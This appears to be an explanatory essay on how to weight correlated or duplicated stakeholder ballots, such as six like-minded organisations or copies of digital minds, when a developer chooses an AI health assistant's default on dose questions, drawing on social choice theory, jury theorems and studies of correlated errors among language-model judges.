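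The EU considered both kinds of weights. Those in the Nice Treaty of 2000 are close to the weights for equal-sized blocks, which account for 96% of their variation, compared with 81% for population. A draft constitution in 2003 proposed weights proportional to population. Barberà and Jackson say the choice depends on how opinion divides within each country. They suspect that neither model is quite right, since even Luxembourg has more than one block but presumably fewer than Germany. The same uncertainty applies to organisations, since a national nurses' association may contain the same dozen factions as a regional one, or several times as many.

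Lionel Penrose had proposed the square root in 1946 as a way to give citizens of large and small countries equal influence. A member changes her group's vote only if the other members split evenly. If the others each choose at random, an even split happens about 8% of the time with 100 others and about 0.8% of the time with 10,000. A member of the larger group therefore has a tenth of the influence over her group's vote. To make up for this, the larger group needs ten times the influence over the final decision, and ten is the square root of the hundredfold difference in size.

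Penrose wanted equal influence, and Barberà and Jackson wanted the highest expected total utility, but both aims lead to square-root weights when groups are large and voters are independent. Maaser and Napel (2015), in *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, also derive these weights for choices along a scale, but call the result fragile because equal influence quickly requires weights proportional to population once opinion polarises along group lines. The choice has political stakes, and an earlier paper by Maaser and Napel describes how Poland lobbied for square-root weights at an EU summit in June 2007. Since the complaint against the P association is that its members agree with one another, anyone using Penrose's rule to reduce its weight would have to show that they actually disagree.

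All of these results assume that preferences are independent across groups, which is plainly false of the six P bodies. Barberà and Jackson acknowledge that the optimal rule is much more complicated without this assumption, because each group's vote is evidence about what members of every other group want. But groups with the same interests should not necessarily count for less. Suppose there are two groups of three people, and each person has a 90% chance of favouring refusal on half of all questions and a 10% chance on the other half. If one group votes for refusal, the expected number of its members who favour refusal minus the number who oppose it is 2.46. This rises to 2.50 if the other group votes the same way and falls to 1.79 if it votes against. When shared interests explain the agreement, the second vote is further evidence that members of the first group want refusal. If a head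 office cast both votes, the second adds no information, and the developer has to find another way to learn what the members want.

### Voters who always lose

A rule that maximises total utility can leave some people with no say. In one of Barberà and Jackson's cases, two groups have one block each and a third has seven. The weights that maximise total utility are 1, 1 and about 2.2, so the two small groups can't change the outcome even when they vote together.

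Hart's reply to the losers of a fair vote was that they might win next time, which is little comfort to people who lose every time. Suppose a developer puts twenty questions to a population in which P members make up 60% and always vote together, and everyone else votes the other way. The P members win every vote. Muñoz cites an argument by Abizadeh that majority rule gives members of a persistent majority more voting power, because outcomes correlate more closely with their preferences. That argument depends on measuring power by how people actually vote, and Muñoz notes, citing Ingham and Kolodny, that such measures are controversial. It also seems odd to say a P member has great power when all twenty results would have been the same if she hadn't voted.

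A permanent minority can have a serious complaint even if it isn't about voting power. But discounting similar ballots is a poor remedy, partly because minorities are often as like-minded as majorities. If 700 people always vote one way and 300 always vote the other, weighting each bloc by the square root of its size gives them weights of about 26 and 17, and the 300 still lose every time. They lose under any discount that leaves the larger bloc with more weight. Merging each bloc into a single ballot would produce a tie, but it would also produce a tie between 999 people and one.

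Discounting helps a minority whose members have little in common, which may be the wrong minority to help. If 60 people agree on every question and the other 40 each have their own mixture of views, square-root weights give the 60 a combined weight of 7.7 and the 40 a combined weight of 40. The 40 then easily win any question on which they happen to agree, although they may be the people who least need protection as a group. The permanent losers lack a share of the twenty decisions, and rules designed to produce proportional outcomes can give them one without reducing anyone's weight.

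### Voters with more at stake

In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey offer another reason to depart from equal votes. They propose giving people power over a decision in proportion to their stakes in it, measured by how much the choice affects their interests, not by how strongly they feel. They argue that equal votes suit general elections, where stakes are roughly equal, but that it is disrespectful to let people with little at stake impose a heavy loss on a minority. On their view, if a decision affects only one person, she should make it alone, and this is how they account for many individual rights.

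They back the proposal with a short theorem. For each pair of options *x* and *y*, give person *i* a voting weight of

|f(I_i(x)) − f(I_i(y))|

where I_i measures how well each option serves her interests and f can give extra priority to people who are badly off. If people vote for what is better for them, the option with more weight behind it is the one with the higher sum of f(I_i). The reason is simple. Each side's total weight is the sum of what its voters stand to gain, so the winning side's gains are larger than the other side's losses.

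In the health-assistant example, with ratings as interests and no extra priority, each P member has a stake of 4 in the choice between refusal and answering with cautions, each Q member 6 and each R member 7. If P has 55% of the people, Q 30% and R 15%, refusal wins an equal vote but loses by 2.20 to 2.85 when votes are weighted by stakes. Weighting by stakes is also why P needed 4,750 of the 7,750 members, or about 61%, in the earlier calculation, when a bare majority would have won an ordinary vote. If f is the square root, which favours people whose ratings are low, P needs about 69%.

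So stakes can reduce the influence of a large, like-minded group, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey give a developer good reason to ask how much a decision matters to people as well as what they prefer. But the reduction depends on how much each member has at stake, not on how alike the members are. A P member's stake is 4 whether nobody shares it or 6,000 people do. If all of them faced a serious overdose risk, their stakes would be high and their combined weight would go up. Similarity doesn't matter in Parfit's discussion of priority either. He allows that we might spare one person a much greater harm before sparing many others smaller ones, if she would otherwise be the worst off, and he suggests judging this by whose life has gone worst overall.

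In practice, somebody has to measure the stakes, and people who know that a rating of 10 carries more weight than a 7 will tend to give 10s. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think outsiders can often tell roughly how much someone has at stake without knowing which option she prefers, so a vote is still needed to learn her preference. A developer could estimate stakes this way for some questions, for example by giving more weight to people who take the medicine in question, but this would be much harder for a question about political humour. Angell and Huseby also dispute the theory in *The All Affected Principle*, arguing that weighting votes by stakes faces serious objections and defending a different criterion based on personal autonomy.

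Voluntary voting can give some extra weight to people with more at stake, without anyone having to measure those stakes. If everyone in a high-stakes minority of 40% votes, they outvote the other 60% whenever fewer than two thirds of that majority vote. Opt-in consultations may therefore favour people with more at stake, though they also favour people with more free time.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey come closest to discounting grouped people when they discuss what they call associational strength. Above a certain size, a group gets media attention and momentum that its members couldn't get separately. Brighouse and Fleurbaey consider this an illegitimate source of unequal influence, and distinguish it from the votes a large group has because it has many members. They would like to counteract the advantage, but doubt that anyone could remove it completely without harming freedom of association.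 One remedy they mention, and credit to Thomas Christiano, is to give all options an equal voice in the deliberation. A developer could do this by giving each position the same space in the briefing material that participants read before they vote, without changing the votes themselves.

### Minds that can be copied

Equal weight becomes harder to defend when voters can multiply at will. Shulman and Bostrom consider digital minds, possible future machines with their own conscious experiences and desires. Software is easy to copy, so such minds could soon outnumber humans, and ordinary democratic principles would then entitle them to political control, including over taxes and property. Shulman and Bostrom expect that if humans could duplicate themselves, constitutions would change to stop people from winning elections by paying for the most "voting-clones", perhaps by making a person share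 her vote with her copies. If such a rule would be acceptable for humans, they argue, it may be acceptable for digital minds too.

Suppose one resident of a town of 600 makes 999 copies of herself. With equal votes, she and her copies outvote her neighbours by 1,000 to 599. If they share her original vote, each has a thousandth of a vote and the neighbours are no worse off than before.

Near-duplicates could be given less political power even if each one matters as much as any other mind. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest that two runs of the same program would produce twice as much conscious experience as one, other things being equal. They also suggest that copies could have the same moral status as other minds while the law limited the political power of illegally made copies, partly to remove the incentive to make them. On this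 view, a government might discount those copies' votes but would still count their suffering in full when deciding whom to help.

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* covers both single minds with enormous claims and large populations whose claims add up. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes Shulman and Bostrom for conflating the two. They cause different problems for a voting scheme. Weighting by stakes would give most of the power to a single mind with an enormous claim, while a thousand copies with ordinary claims are a problem for equal weight.

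With the divided association, the developer could undo the effect of splitting by going back to counting people. That wouldn't work for copies, because each copy may be a new person with her own claim. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, societies must either modify one-person-one-vote or regulate the creation of such minds. An advantage of regulation is that every existing mind can keep a full vote. Making copies share a vote could become unfair over time, because two copies might spend ten years in different jobs and end up with opposed interests but only half a vote each.

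Both remedies are meant to counter manufactured votes, but similarity between ballots is a poor way to detect them, as it was with fake public comments. A company could give a million minds varied tastes and still make them all vote its way on the one question it cared about.

Developers who poll AI models today mostly face a simpler problem. Bostrom and Shulman say it isn't obvious whether present or near-term AIs are conscious to any degree. Whether or not they are, simulated respondents are meant to stand in for somebody else, so extra runs add no new claims. If a developer asks a model how it would like to be treated, the answer might be a claim of the model's own. But the developer decides how many times to run the model, and so has good reason to set the combined weight of all the runs beforehand.

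## Do similar judgements carry less evidence?

Suppose the developer treats the ballots as evidence about which default would work best, and the six P bodies all relied on the same review of overdose cases. The developer then needs to know how much evidence the sixth P ballot adds to the first five, and it may add none.

### The jury theorem

The usual argument for consulting many people goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. It assumes that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and that every voter has the same better-than-even chance of picking it. If the voters make their mistakes independently, the majority is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. When each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time in a group of three and 90% of the time in a group of nine.

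Suppose the nine organisations vote on whether full answers about doses cause more overdoses than they prevent, and each has a 70% chance of being right. If the P bodies all repeat the review's conclusion, they have six of the nine votes, so the majority is right only when the review is, 70% of the time, and the Q and R bodies can't change the result. If the developer counts the six P votes as one, there are four independent votes, and the result is right 78% of the time when a coin toss breaks ties.

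Copies can also make a good panel worse. If two newcomers join a panel of three independent judges and copy one of them, that judge controls three of the five votes, and the panel's accuracy falls from 78% to that judge's own 70%. Similarly, Kaniovski (2008) proves that when a jury's members are all alike, positive correlation lowers the jury's chance of being right. Enlarging the jury can lower that chance further until the jury reaches a certain size, after which more members help.

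Large groups can still be useful when their members' judgements are correlated. *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes* (Ladha, 1991) was an early study of the problem. In later models, the theorem generally survives low correlation, though the models differ on how much is too much. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) shows that a suitable voting rule still converges on the right answer if the average covariance between voters becomes small as the population grows. That could happen in a country of many small cliques, but not in one where everyone got their facts from the same broadcaster.

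Franz Dietrich and Christian List modelled that second case in 2004, with jurors who all see the same evidence. As the jury grows, its chance of being right approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading. If one review in five is misleading, a million careful people who all read the same review will still be wrong one time in five. Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann surveyed these results in *Jury Theorems* (2021). In a handbook chapter, they argue that the conclusion that huge groups are infallible comes from unjustified premises, but that larger groups really are more reliable than smaller ones.

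### The effective number of judgements

Ballots can also be numerical estimates, such as how many users in 1,000 will take a dangerous dose. Suppose each of *n* judges reports the true value plus an error. The errors average zero, they all have variance σ², and any two of them have correlation *r*. The variance of the judges' average is then

(1/n²) · [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] = σ² · [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

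The first term in the brackets comes from each judge's own error, and the second from the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of judges. An average of *m* independent judges would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number, which is how many independent judges would be as informative as the correlated ones:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

| Error correlation | 6 judges | 100 judges | Limit for any number |
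|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 4 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

As judges are added, the effective number of independent judges approaches a limit of 1/r, where r is the correlation between their judgements. At a correlation of 0.1, which most people would call weak, going from 100 judges to 200 raises the effective number from 9.2 to 9.6. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied bounds of this kind and called them "remarkably low". Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, list the usual reasons experts err together, including similar training and access to the same data.

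The formula covers only errors that average out to zero over many questions. If every judge overstates every overdose rate by 2 in 1,000, the average is too high by the same amount however many judges there are, even when *r* is zero.

### Weights from the error covariances

A plain average is a poor way to combine judges when some of them share errors and others don't. Let *C* be the table, or matrix, of the covariances between the judges' errors, and let the weights *w* add up to 1. The weighted average has error variance wᵀCw. At the best weights, the developer can't reduce this variance by moving a little weight from one judge to another, which means that every judge's error has the same covariance with the combined error. So *Cw* must be a multiple of **1**, a column of ones, and

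w = C⁻¹**1** / (**1**ᵀC⁻¹**1**)

When judges are equally reliable, a cluster whose members share errors only with each other gets a total weight equal to its effective number, relative to a weight of 1 for an independent judge. Suppose 20 judges have errors correlated at 0.9 and another 4 are independent. The cluster's effective number is 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.9) = 1.1, so its share of the weight is 1.1 / 5.1, or 22%, compared with 83% in a plain average. With these weights, the 24 judges are worth 5.1 independent judges. With equal weights they are worth only 1.6, so a developer would do better to leave out the cluster and average the four independent judges than to average all 24.

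The same reasoning applies to the health assistant if the ratings are estimates of how good each default would be. If only the P bodies share errors, refusal wins when their effective number is above 4.75. The six P bodies fall below that once their error correlation exceeds about 0.05. If the Q bodies share errors to the same degree, the correlation threshold is about 0.06. So a developer that treats the ballots as evidence, and thinks the P bodies' sources overlap even slightly, should choose answers with cautions.

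When judges differ in reliability, the formula can produce weights that stakeholders are unlikely to accept. If one judge's errors have a standard deviation of 1, another's have 2, and the correlation is 0.8, the weights are 1.33 and −0.33 respectively. The negative weight is statistically sound because when the less reliable judge gives the higher estimate, both estimates are probably too high, and the more reliable judge's estimate needs to be lowered. But a patients' group with a negative weight would make refusal less likely by rating it more highly.

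Delemazure, Durand and Mathieu (2023), in *Aggregating Correlated Estimations with (Almost) no Training*, tested several rules on artificial data with 20 correlated judges and 4 independent ones. Each choice had 20 options whose true values came from a normal distribution. The correlated judges shared an error as large as the typical difference between options, and each also had an individual error a tenth of that size, so their errors had a correlation of about 0.99. The paper scored each rule by the quality of the option it chose, from 0% for the worst option to 100% for the best, averaged over 10,000 choices.

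| Rule | Average result |
|---|---|
| One judge alone | 85% |
| Highest total score | 88% |
| Highest product of scores | 89% |
| Most scores above the judge's own average | 92% |
| Embedded Voting | 95% |
| Covariance weights, estimated from 1,000 earlier options | 95% |
| Covariance weights, estimated from the current 20 options | 80% |
| Covariance weights, from the true error model | 95% |

Adding up 24 judges' scores was barely better than using one judge's scores. Counting only whether each score was above average helped, because a huge shared error then had no more effect than a small one. Delemazure and colleagues designed Embedded Voting, which infers groups from how similarly judges score the options and multiplies the groups' totals, so that enlarging a group doesn't change the ranking. Without any earlier data, it did as well as using the true error model.

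For a developer, the most important results are the 80% and 95% for the same kind of weights. Covariance weights did worse than a single judge when they were estimated from too little data. Embedded Voting without earlier data also dropped to 75% when there were only two options, compared with 86% for the best rules. The health assistant has three options, so its nine ballots alone provide very little data for estimating anything. The experiment also gave every judge the same accuracy, which no real panel has.

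### Agreement without shared error

Competent judges tend to agree because they tend to be right. Suppose a question's answer is equally likely to be yes or no, and each judge is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. Any two of them agree on 82% of questions, and their votes have a correlation of 0.64. A developer that put 0.64 into the formula would count ten such judges as 1.5 independent judges, although their errors are uncorrelated and they should count as ten. Judges who are right only 60% of the time agree on 52% of questions, so discounting for agreement would reduce their weight much less than that of more accurate judges.

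Experts' opinions are often highly correlated. Broomell and Budescu describe a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its annual page sales from the same five pieces of information, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Some of that correlation came from shared error, and some arose because the staff noticed real differences in sales between years.

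A developer can't tell from scores alone whether judges agree because they are right or because they share an error. Delemazure and colleagues give the example of two judges who both score one option at 10 and another at 15. Both judges may be exactly right, or the options may be equally good and the judges may share an error of 5. The developer needs to measure when each judge is wrong, using questions whose answers it can find by other means.

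Estimating the correlations between judges takes many questions with known answers, because even 24 judges have 276 pairwise correlations. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* notes that when there are few past forecasts, simple methods that ignore skill or correlation have performed well in practice, and that one explanation is the error in estimating skill and correlation. A developer with a dozen checkable questions would probably do better to make one rough guess at the correlation within each known cluster than to estimate all 276 correlations.

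### People who believe what someone else believes

Philosophers have argued about an extreme kind of correlation, where one person believes something only because another does. In "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), Alvin Goldman asked whether a layperson should side with the expert who has more supporters. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru says. Goldman argued that once we know what the guru believes, the followers' agreement adds no evidence.

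Probability theory makes the claim precise. If *X* is the event that the guru endorses a claim *H*, and *Y* that a follower does, the strength of their joint testimony is

[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)]

A follower who repeats everything is as likely to endorse the guru's false claims as his true ones, so the second factor is 1. If the guru is right 70% of the time on a question where we have no prior view, his word alone makes *H* 70% likely, and endorsements from a thousand such followers don't change that. If a follower instead checks a little, and repeats 90% of the guru's true claims but only 60% of his false ones, the second factor is 1.5 and *H* becomes 78% likely. An independent judge who is right 70% of the time would have raised it to 84%.

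David Coady replied in "When Experts Disagree" (2006) that even a follower who repeats everything may have made a good choice of whom to follow. If people are better than chance at recognising experts, a large following is some evidence of expertise. Jennifer Lackey, in "Disagreement and Belief Dependence" (2013), argued that most people who rely on others still monitor what they hear and would reject claims that clashed with what they know. Their agreement then carries some weight of its own, even though they got the view from someone else.

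Goldman can accept both replies as describing followers whose second factor is above 1, or evidence about the guru's reliability. So the dispute is largely about how common mindless followers are. A P branch that has to adopt head office's line adds nothing to head office's ballot. A patients' charity that compared the association's record with its rivals' before joining adds a little, for Coady's reason. A charity whose medical officer read the overdose review and would have objected to an obvious blunder adds something, for Lackey's reason. But if five medical officers trained at the same school would all miss the same blunder, the fifth adds much less than the first.

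### When a value judgement is evidence

A judgement can be wrong only if there is a right answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann call the existence of an objectively correct alternative the main metaphysical assumption behind jury theorems. Questions about overdose rates have right answers, but whether there is a right answer about withholding information from adults who ask for it is disputed in metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are about.

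Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. On this view, a ballot can be evidence about what the assistant ought to do if the voter answers such questions better than chance. But a shared upbringing can cause shared moral errors, so ballots from ten thousand people of one religious tradition, or from ten thousand graduates who read the same newspapers, may provide only as much evidence as a few independent judgements. The developer has no list of correct moral answers against which to measure these errors. It would have to choose the answers itself, and its own moral mistakes would affect whose ballots it discounted.

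Anti-realists deny that there are moral truths of that kind. Expressivists, for example, think that moral judgements express attitudes. If a P member cares more about caution and a Q member cares more about frankness, perhaps neither is mistaken, in which case there is no error to discount. But some anti-realists leave room for mistakes. Simon Blackburn, an expressivist, tried to explain how we can sensibly call our own moral views fallible. Many constructivists hold that the right answer is the one people would accept under suitable conditions, such as full information. On that view, a ballot is fallible evidence of what the voter would think under those conditions, and voters who all read the same misleading briefing can be wrong together. But if each ballot is mainly evidence of that voter's own considered view, another voter's identical ballot doesn't make it redundant.

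A developer can separate the factual questions from the rest without settling this. It could ask the nine organisations how many of every 1,000 people who get full answers will take a dangerous dose, and then ask people how high that number would have to be to justify refusing everybody. Suppose the six P bodies, relying on their one review, say 8 and the other three bodies say 2. The plain average is 6, but it falls to 3.5 if the six P estimates count as one. The developer can report 3.5 to everyone, explain where it came from, and put the second question to a vote in which each person counts equally. This reduces the P bodies' influence over the estimate without taking votes away from their members. A P member who would refuse everybody at anything above 5 may now prefer cautions.

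Other questions put to stakeholders are factual too, including whether refusals push people towards worse sources and how pharmacists answer such questions now. Even "What do your members want?" is a factual question when a developer asks an organisation's director. If three directors base their answers on the same opinion poll, the developer has only one poll's worth of evidence.

### Language models as judges

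Researchers have measured shared errors most thoroughly in language models, because models can be tested on thousands of questions that have trusted answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The trusted answer to each of 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine together provided about as much evidence as 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, whereas the majority vote of nine independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. The best single model did almost exactly as well as the panel.

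All nine models agreed on 319 items and were all wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Developers often keep only the training examples on which several AI judges agree, which lets through the mistakes the judges share. Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much, as the three most correlated pairs each paired models from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

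Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones on tasks of this type. The comparison is rough because it uses labels drawn at random from the pool of 100 rather than the labels of ten actual people. Kohli acknowledges that on some ambiguous items the "errors" may be reasonable minority readings.

Accuracy doesn't cure the problem and may make it worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to give the same answer when both were wrong. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared panels that had to pick the better of two responses. One panel had five small models that anyone can download, each judging with two different prompts. Another had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. These are the results on 400 pairs of responses:

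| Panel | Average accuracy of a judge | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten small-model judges | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60% |
| Three frontier judges | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93% |
| Six frontier and five small-model judges | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 92% |

The three frontier judges had by far the lowest effective number and the most accurate majority, though the ten-judge panel's accuracy would be higher if ties didn't count as wrong. An effective number of 1.4 means the panel is equivalent to 1.4 independent judges of the same quality, and one excellent judge can be better than four mediocre ones. So a developer that picked the panel with the highest effective number could easily pick a bad one. The number is useful for deciding how far to trust a panel's agreement. For example, Hossain and colleagues show that when ten judges each assess the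 same 100 pairs, the common mistake of treating the 1,000 votes as independent can make one system look significantly better than another. In up to 28% of their resampled comparisons, the result was significant when each vote counted as one observation but not when each pair did.

A panel's majority can be unreliable even when the average correlation between its judges is low. Hossain and colleagues found that when a few judges share a weakness, the measured correlation across the whole panel can fall while the majority becomes less reliable.

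Better weights have done little to improve AI panels so far. In Kohli's tests, weighting models by accuracy or by estimated error patterns closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Weights based on the correlations closed 21% on one dataset and did worse than a simple majority on another. Covariance weights worked in the earlier example because they could shift weight to four independent judges, but a panel of nine similar models may not have any.

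Some reported correlations overstate how much models share mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 yes-or-no questions and found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, which would make the three equivalent to about 1.2 independent models. It defined error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. But by that definition, two perfect forecasters who both gave a fair coin a 50% chance of heads would have identical errors on every toss, so their errors would have a correlation of 1 even though neither made a mistake. Part of the reported correlation may therefore just reflect the unpredictability of events.

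Simulated survey participants are usually runs of one model, so they are likely to be even more alike than AI judges. In "Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?" (2024), Bisbee and colleagues had ChatGPT play a range of Americans and rate social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those in a large national survey, but individual ratings varied less than real people's, and small changes in the prompt's wording altered the results. Kohli also cites work that found very similar outputs on open-ended tasks, both within one model and between models from different companies.

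Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same base model with different random seeds, and the judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39. If simulated participants' errors were correlated to the same degree, a thousand participants would provide less evidence than three independent ones. Weighting the participants differently wouldn't help, since the same model generates all of them. But the developer can check a simulated night nurse's answers by asking real night nurses, since the answers are predictions of what they would say.

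## Which common aggregation rules change their result when a group is duplicated?

Shared interests and shared evidence bear on how much a sixth P ballot should add, but how much it does add depends on the aggregation rule. Suppose *n* identical P bodies advise the health assistant's developer, along with the two Q bodies and one R body from before. None of the rules below chooses refusal when there is only one P body, so we can compare them by how many P bodies it takes for refusal to win.

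Pairwise majority compares the options two at a time. The *n* P bodies all prefer refusal to cautions and the other three bodies all prefer cautions, so refusal wins once *n* reaches 4, by 4 to 3. It beats full answers by the same margin. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. Refusal gets 2*n* points, all from the P bodies, while cautions gets *n* points from them and 4 from the others. They tie at 8 when *n* is 4, and refusal leads by 10 to 9 when *n* is 5.

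A sum of utilities also needs five P bodies, as we saw earlier. Nash welfare multiplies the utilities instead of adding them:

refusal: 10^n × 1 × 1 × 3 = 3 × 10^n

cautions: 6^n × 7 × 7 × 10 = 490 × 6^n

Refusal wins when (10/6)^n is greater than 490/3, or about 163. This takes at least ten P bodies, since (10/6)^n is about 99 when *n* is nine and about 165 when *n* is ten. Maximin chooses the option whose lowest utility is highest. The lowest utility for cautions is 6, from a P body, and the lowest for refusal is 1, from a Q body, so cautions wins for every *n*.

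| Rule | Refusal | Strongest rival | P bodies needed for refusal to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most first places | n | 2 (full answers) | 3 |
| Pairwise majority | n supporters | 3 supporters | 4 |
| Borda count | 2n | n + 4 | 5 |
| Sum of utilities | 10n + 5 | 6n + 24 | 5 |
| Product of utilities | 3 × 10^n | 490 × 6^n | 10 |
| Maximin | 1 | 6 | never |

Under all of these rules except maximin, each P ballot adds a fixed amount to refusal's lead over cautions, such as one Borda point or four units of utility, so enough copies will overcome any deficit. This is also true of the product, because its logarithm is a sum, but the product needs more copies because it depends on ratios. A Q body rates cautions seven times as high as refusal, while a P body rates refusal only 1.67 times as high as cautions.

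The product's threshold of ten also depends on where the scale starts. If the developer relabelled the ratings from 0 to 9, each Q body's 1 for refusal would become 0, and refusal's product would be 0 however many P bodies there were. The relabelling wouldn't change how the options rank by sum. A developer who uses Nash welfare therefore needs to know what a utility of zero means, which a survey scale doesn't define.

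Maximin ignores copies, but a single ballot of a new kind can change its result. If one more organisation joined and rated cautions at 1, the lowest rating for cautions would fall from 6 to 1 and all three options would tie. This would happen whether six P bodies or six thousand had rated cautions at 6.

### Counting heads among the worst off

Maximin can't choose between options with the same lowest rating. If the developer ruled out cautions, refusal and full answers would tie at 1 for every *n*. Leximin is a refinement that breaks such ties by comparing the second-lowest ratings, then the third-lowest, and so on. Here are the ratings in ascending order:

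| P bodies | Refusal | Full answers | Leximin chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 3, 10 | 1, 4, 10, 10 | full answers |
| 2 | 1, 1, 3, 10, 10 | 1, 1, 4, 10, 10 | full answers |
| 3 | 1, 1, 3, 10, 10, 10 | 1, 1, 1, 4, 10, 10 | refusal |

Adding the third P body changes the result because full answers then have three ratings of 1, while refusal still has only two. So leximin isn't fully duplication invariant. When options share the same lowest rating, it favors the one that fewer stakeholders gave that rating, and each copy counts as a stakeholder.

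Maskin's *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* (1979) used a weaker form of duplication invariance that leximin does satisfy. It applies only when no two options share a rating. The lowest ratings then always differ, so leximin never has to count. With cautions back on the list, leximin, like maximin, chooses it for every *n*.

### What duplication invariance costs

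Some rules satisfy both anonymity and duplication invariance in full, but their results can't depend on how many people cast each kind of ballot. To prove this, suppose we remove the repeated ballots from any collection one at a time. Each removal undoes the addition of an exact copy, so by duplication invariance the result never changes. This leaves one ballot of each kind, and by anonymity it doesn't matter who cast each one. Any two collections that contain the same kinds of ballot must therefore have the same result.

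The rule must then treat a million P bodies against one Q body the same as one against one, and likewise for one P body against a million Q bodies. If there are two options, voters only say which they prefer, and the rule treats the options alike, one against one must be a tie, so a million against one is also a tie. Merging identical ballots before counting them has this effect, as we saw with Taurek's rescuer, but the proof covers every rule that meets the two conditions.

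Duplication invariance implies anonymity, so a rule can't satisfy duplication invariance by giving up anonymity. *A Characterization of the Maximin Rule in the Context of Voting* (Congar and Merlin, 2009) states this as a theorem for elections in which the set of voters can change. To pass Ann's ballot to a newcomer, Bea, we can add Bea as a copy of Ann and then remove Ann as a copy of Bea. Neither step changes the result, so by repeating such steps we can swap any voters' ballots without changing it.

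The developer could instead require duplication invariance only for copies known to come from one source, such as six branches with one head office. The aggregation rule would then depend on facts about the voters as well as their ballots, as it does when a cluster of stakeholders shares a fixed weight.

Invariance to exact duplicates may not give the developer the protection they wanted, because near-copies can still change the result. For example, suppose a rule deletes repeated ballots and adds up the utilities on the rest. With one ballot each from P, Q and R, cautions beats refusal by 23 to 14. But if the six P bodies rate refusal at 10, 9.99, 9.98, 9.97, 9.96 and 9.95, their ballots all differ, so all six count and refusal wins by 63.85 to 53. Maximin handles near-copies better, because adding a body whose ratings are all within 0.01 of an existing body's can lower an option's minimum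 by at most 0.01.

### Choosing without knowing the state of the world

Decision theorists have studied duplication in problems where someone must choose an action without any idea how likely the possible states of the world are. Such a problem can be written as a table with a row for each action and a column for each state. *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) compared rules for making these choices by the conditions they satisfy. One condition in the 1954 version is column duplication, which requires that repeating a column leave the ranking of actions unchanged.

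The condition rules out treating all states as equally likely. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, gives an example with two states. One action yields 8 in the first state and 2 in the second, and another yields 1 and 7, so their averages are 5 and 4. If the second state is split into two identical ones, the averages become 4 and 5, and the ranking reverses. If we read the states as stakeholders, copying one stakeholder changes which action has the higher sum of utilities.

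In *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance* (1977, first appeared in 1972), Arrow and Hurwicz set out to describe complete ignorance without assuming a fixed list of states. As Maskin restates their theorem, if a rule ranks actions consistently, ignores the labels of the states, never counts an action as worse than another when its outcomes are at least as good in every state, and satisfies column duplication, then it can depend only on each action's best and worst outcomes.

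Gustafsson has a short proof of a related result that also helps to explain this one. Here it is with three stakeholders in place of three states:

| Option | Body 1 | Body 2 | Body 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Z | 9 | 9 | 1 |

Body 3 rates X and Y exactly as Body 2 does, so a rule that ignores duplicates must compare X and Y as if Body 3 were absent. Without Body 3, X has ratings of 9 and 1, and Y has 1 and 9, so they tie by symmetry. Y and Z also tie, because each has two 9s and a 1. X therefore ties with Z, even though Z is better than X for Body 2 and no worse for anyone else.

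The proof assumes that the comparison of two options doesn't depend on any other option, and that two options tied with the same third option are tied with each other. Under these assumptions, a duplication-invariant rule has to rank two options equally even when one is better for some group and worse for none. Maximin ranks X and Z equally because the lowest rating of each is 1. Leximin chooses Z, so it can't be fully duplication invariant.

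The same tie leads to Arrow and Hurwicz's result. Suppose an option's lowest rating is 1 and its highest is 9, with others in between. The option is at least as good as a version with every rating below 9 cut to 1, and no better than a version with every rating above 1 raised to 9. Those two versions tie for the same reason that X and Z do, so the original ties with both, whatever its middle ratings are.

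A rule may still mix the best and worst outcomes. The Hurwicz criterion gives an option the score

α × (highest utility) + (1 − α) × (lowest utility)

where α is between 0 and 1 and measures optimism. In the health-assistant example, every option has a highest rating of 10 from somebody. Cautions therefore wins for any α below 1, however many P bodies there are, and when α is 1 all three options tie.

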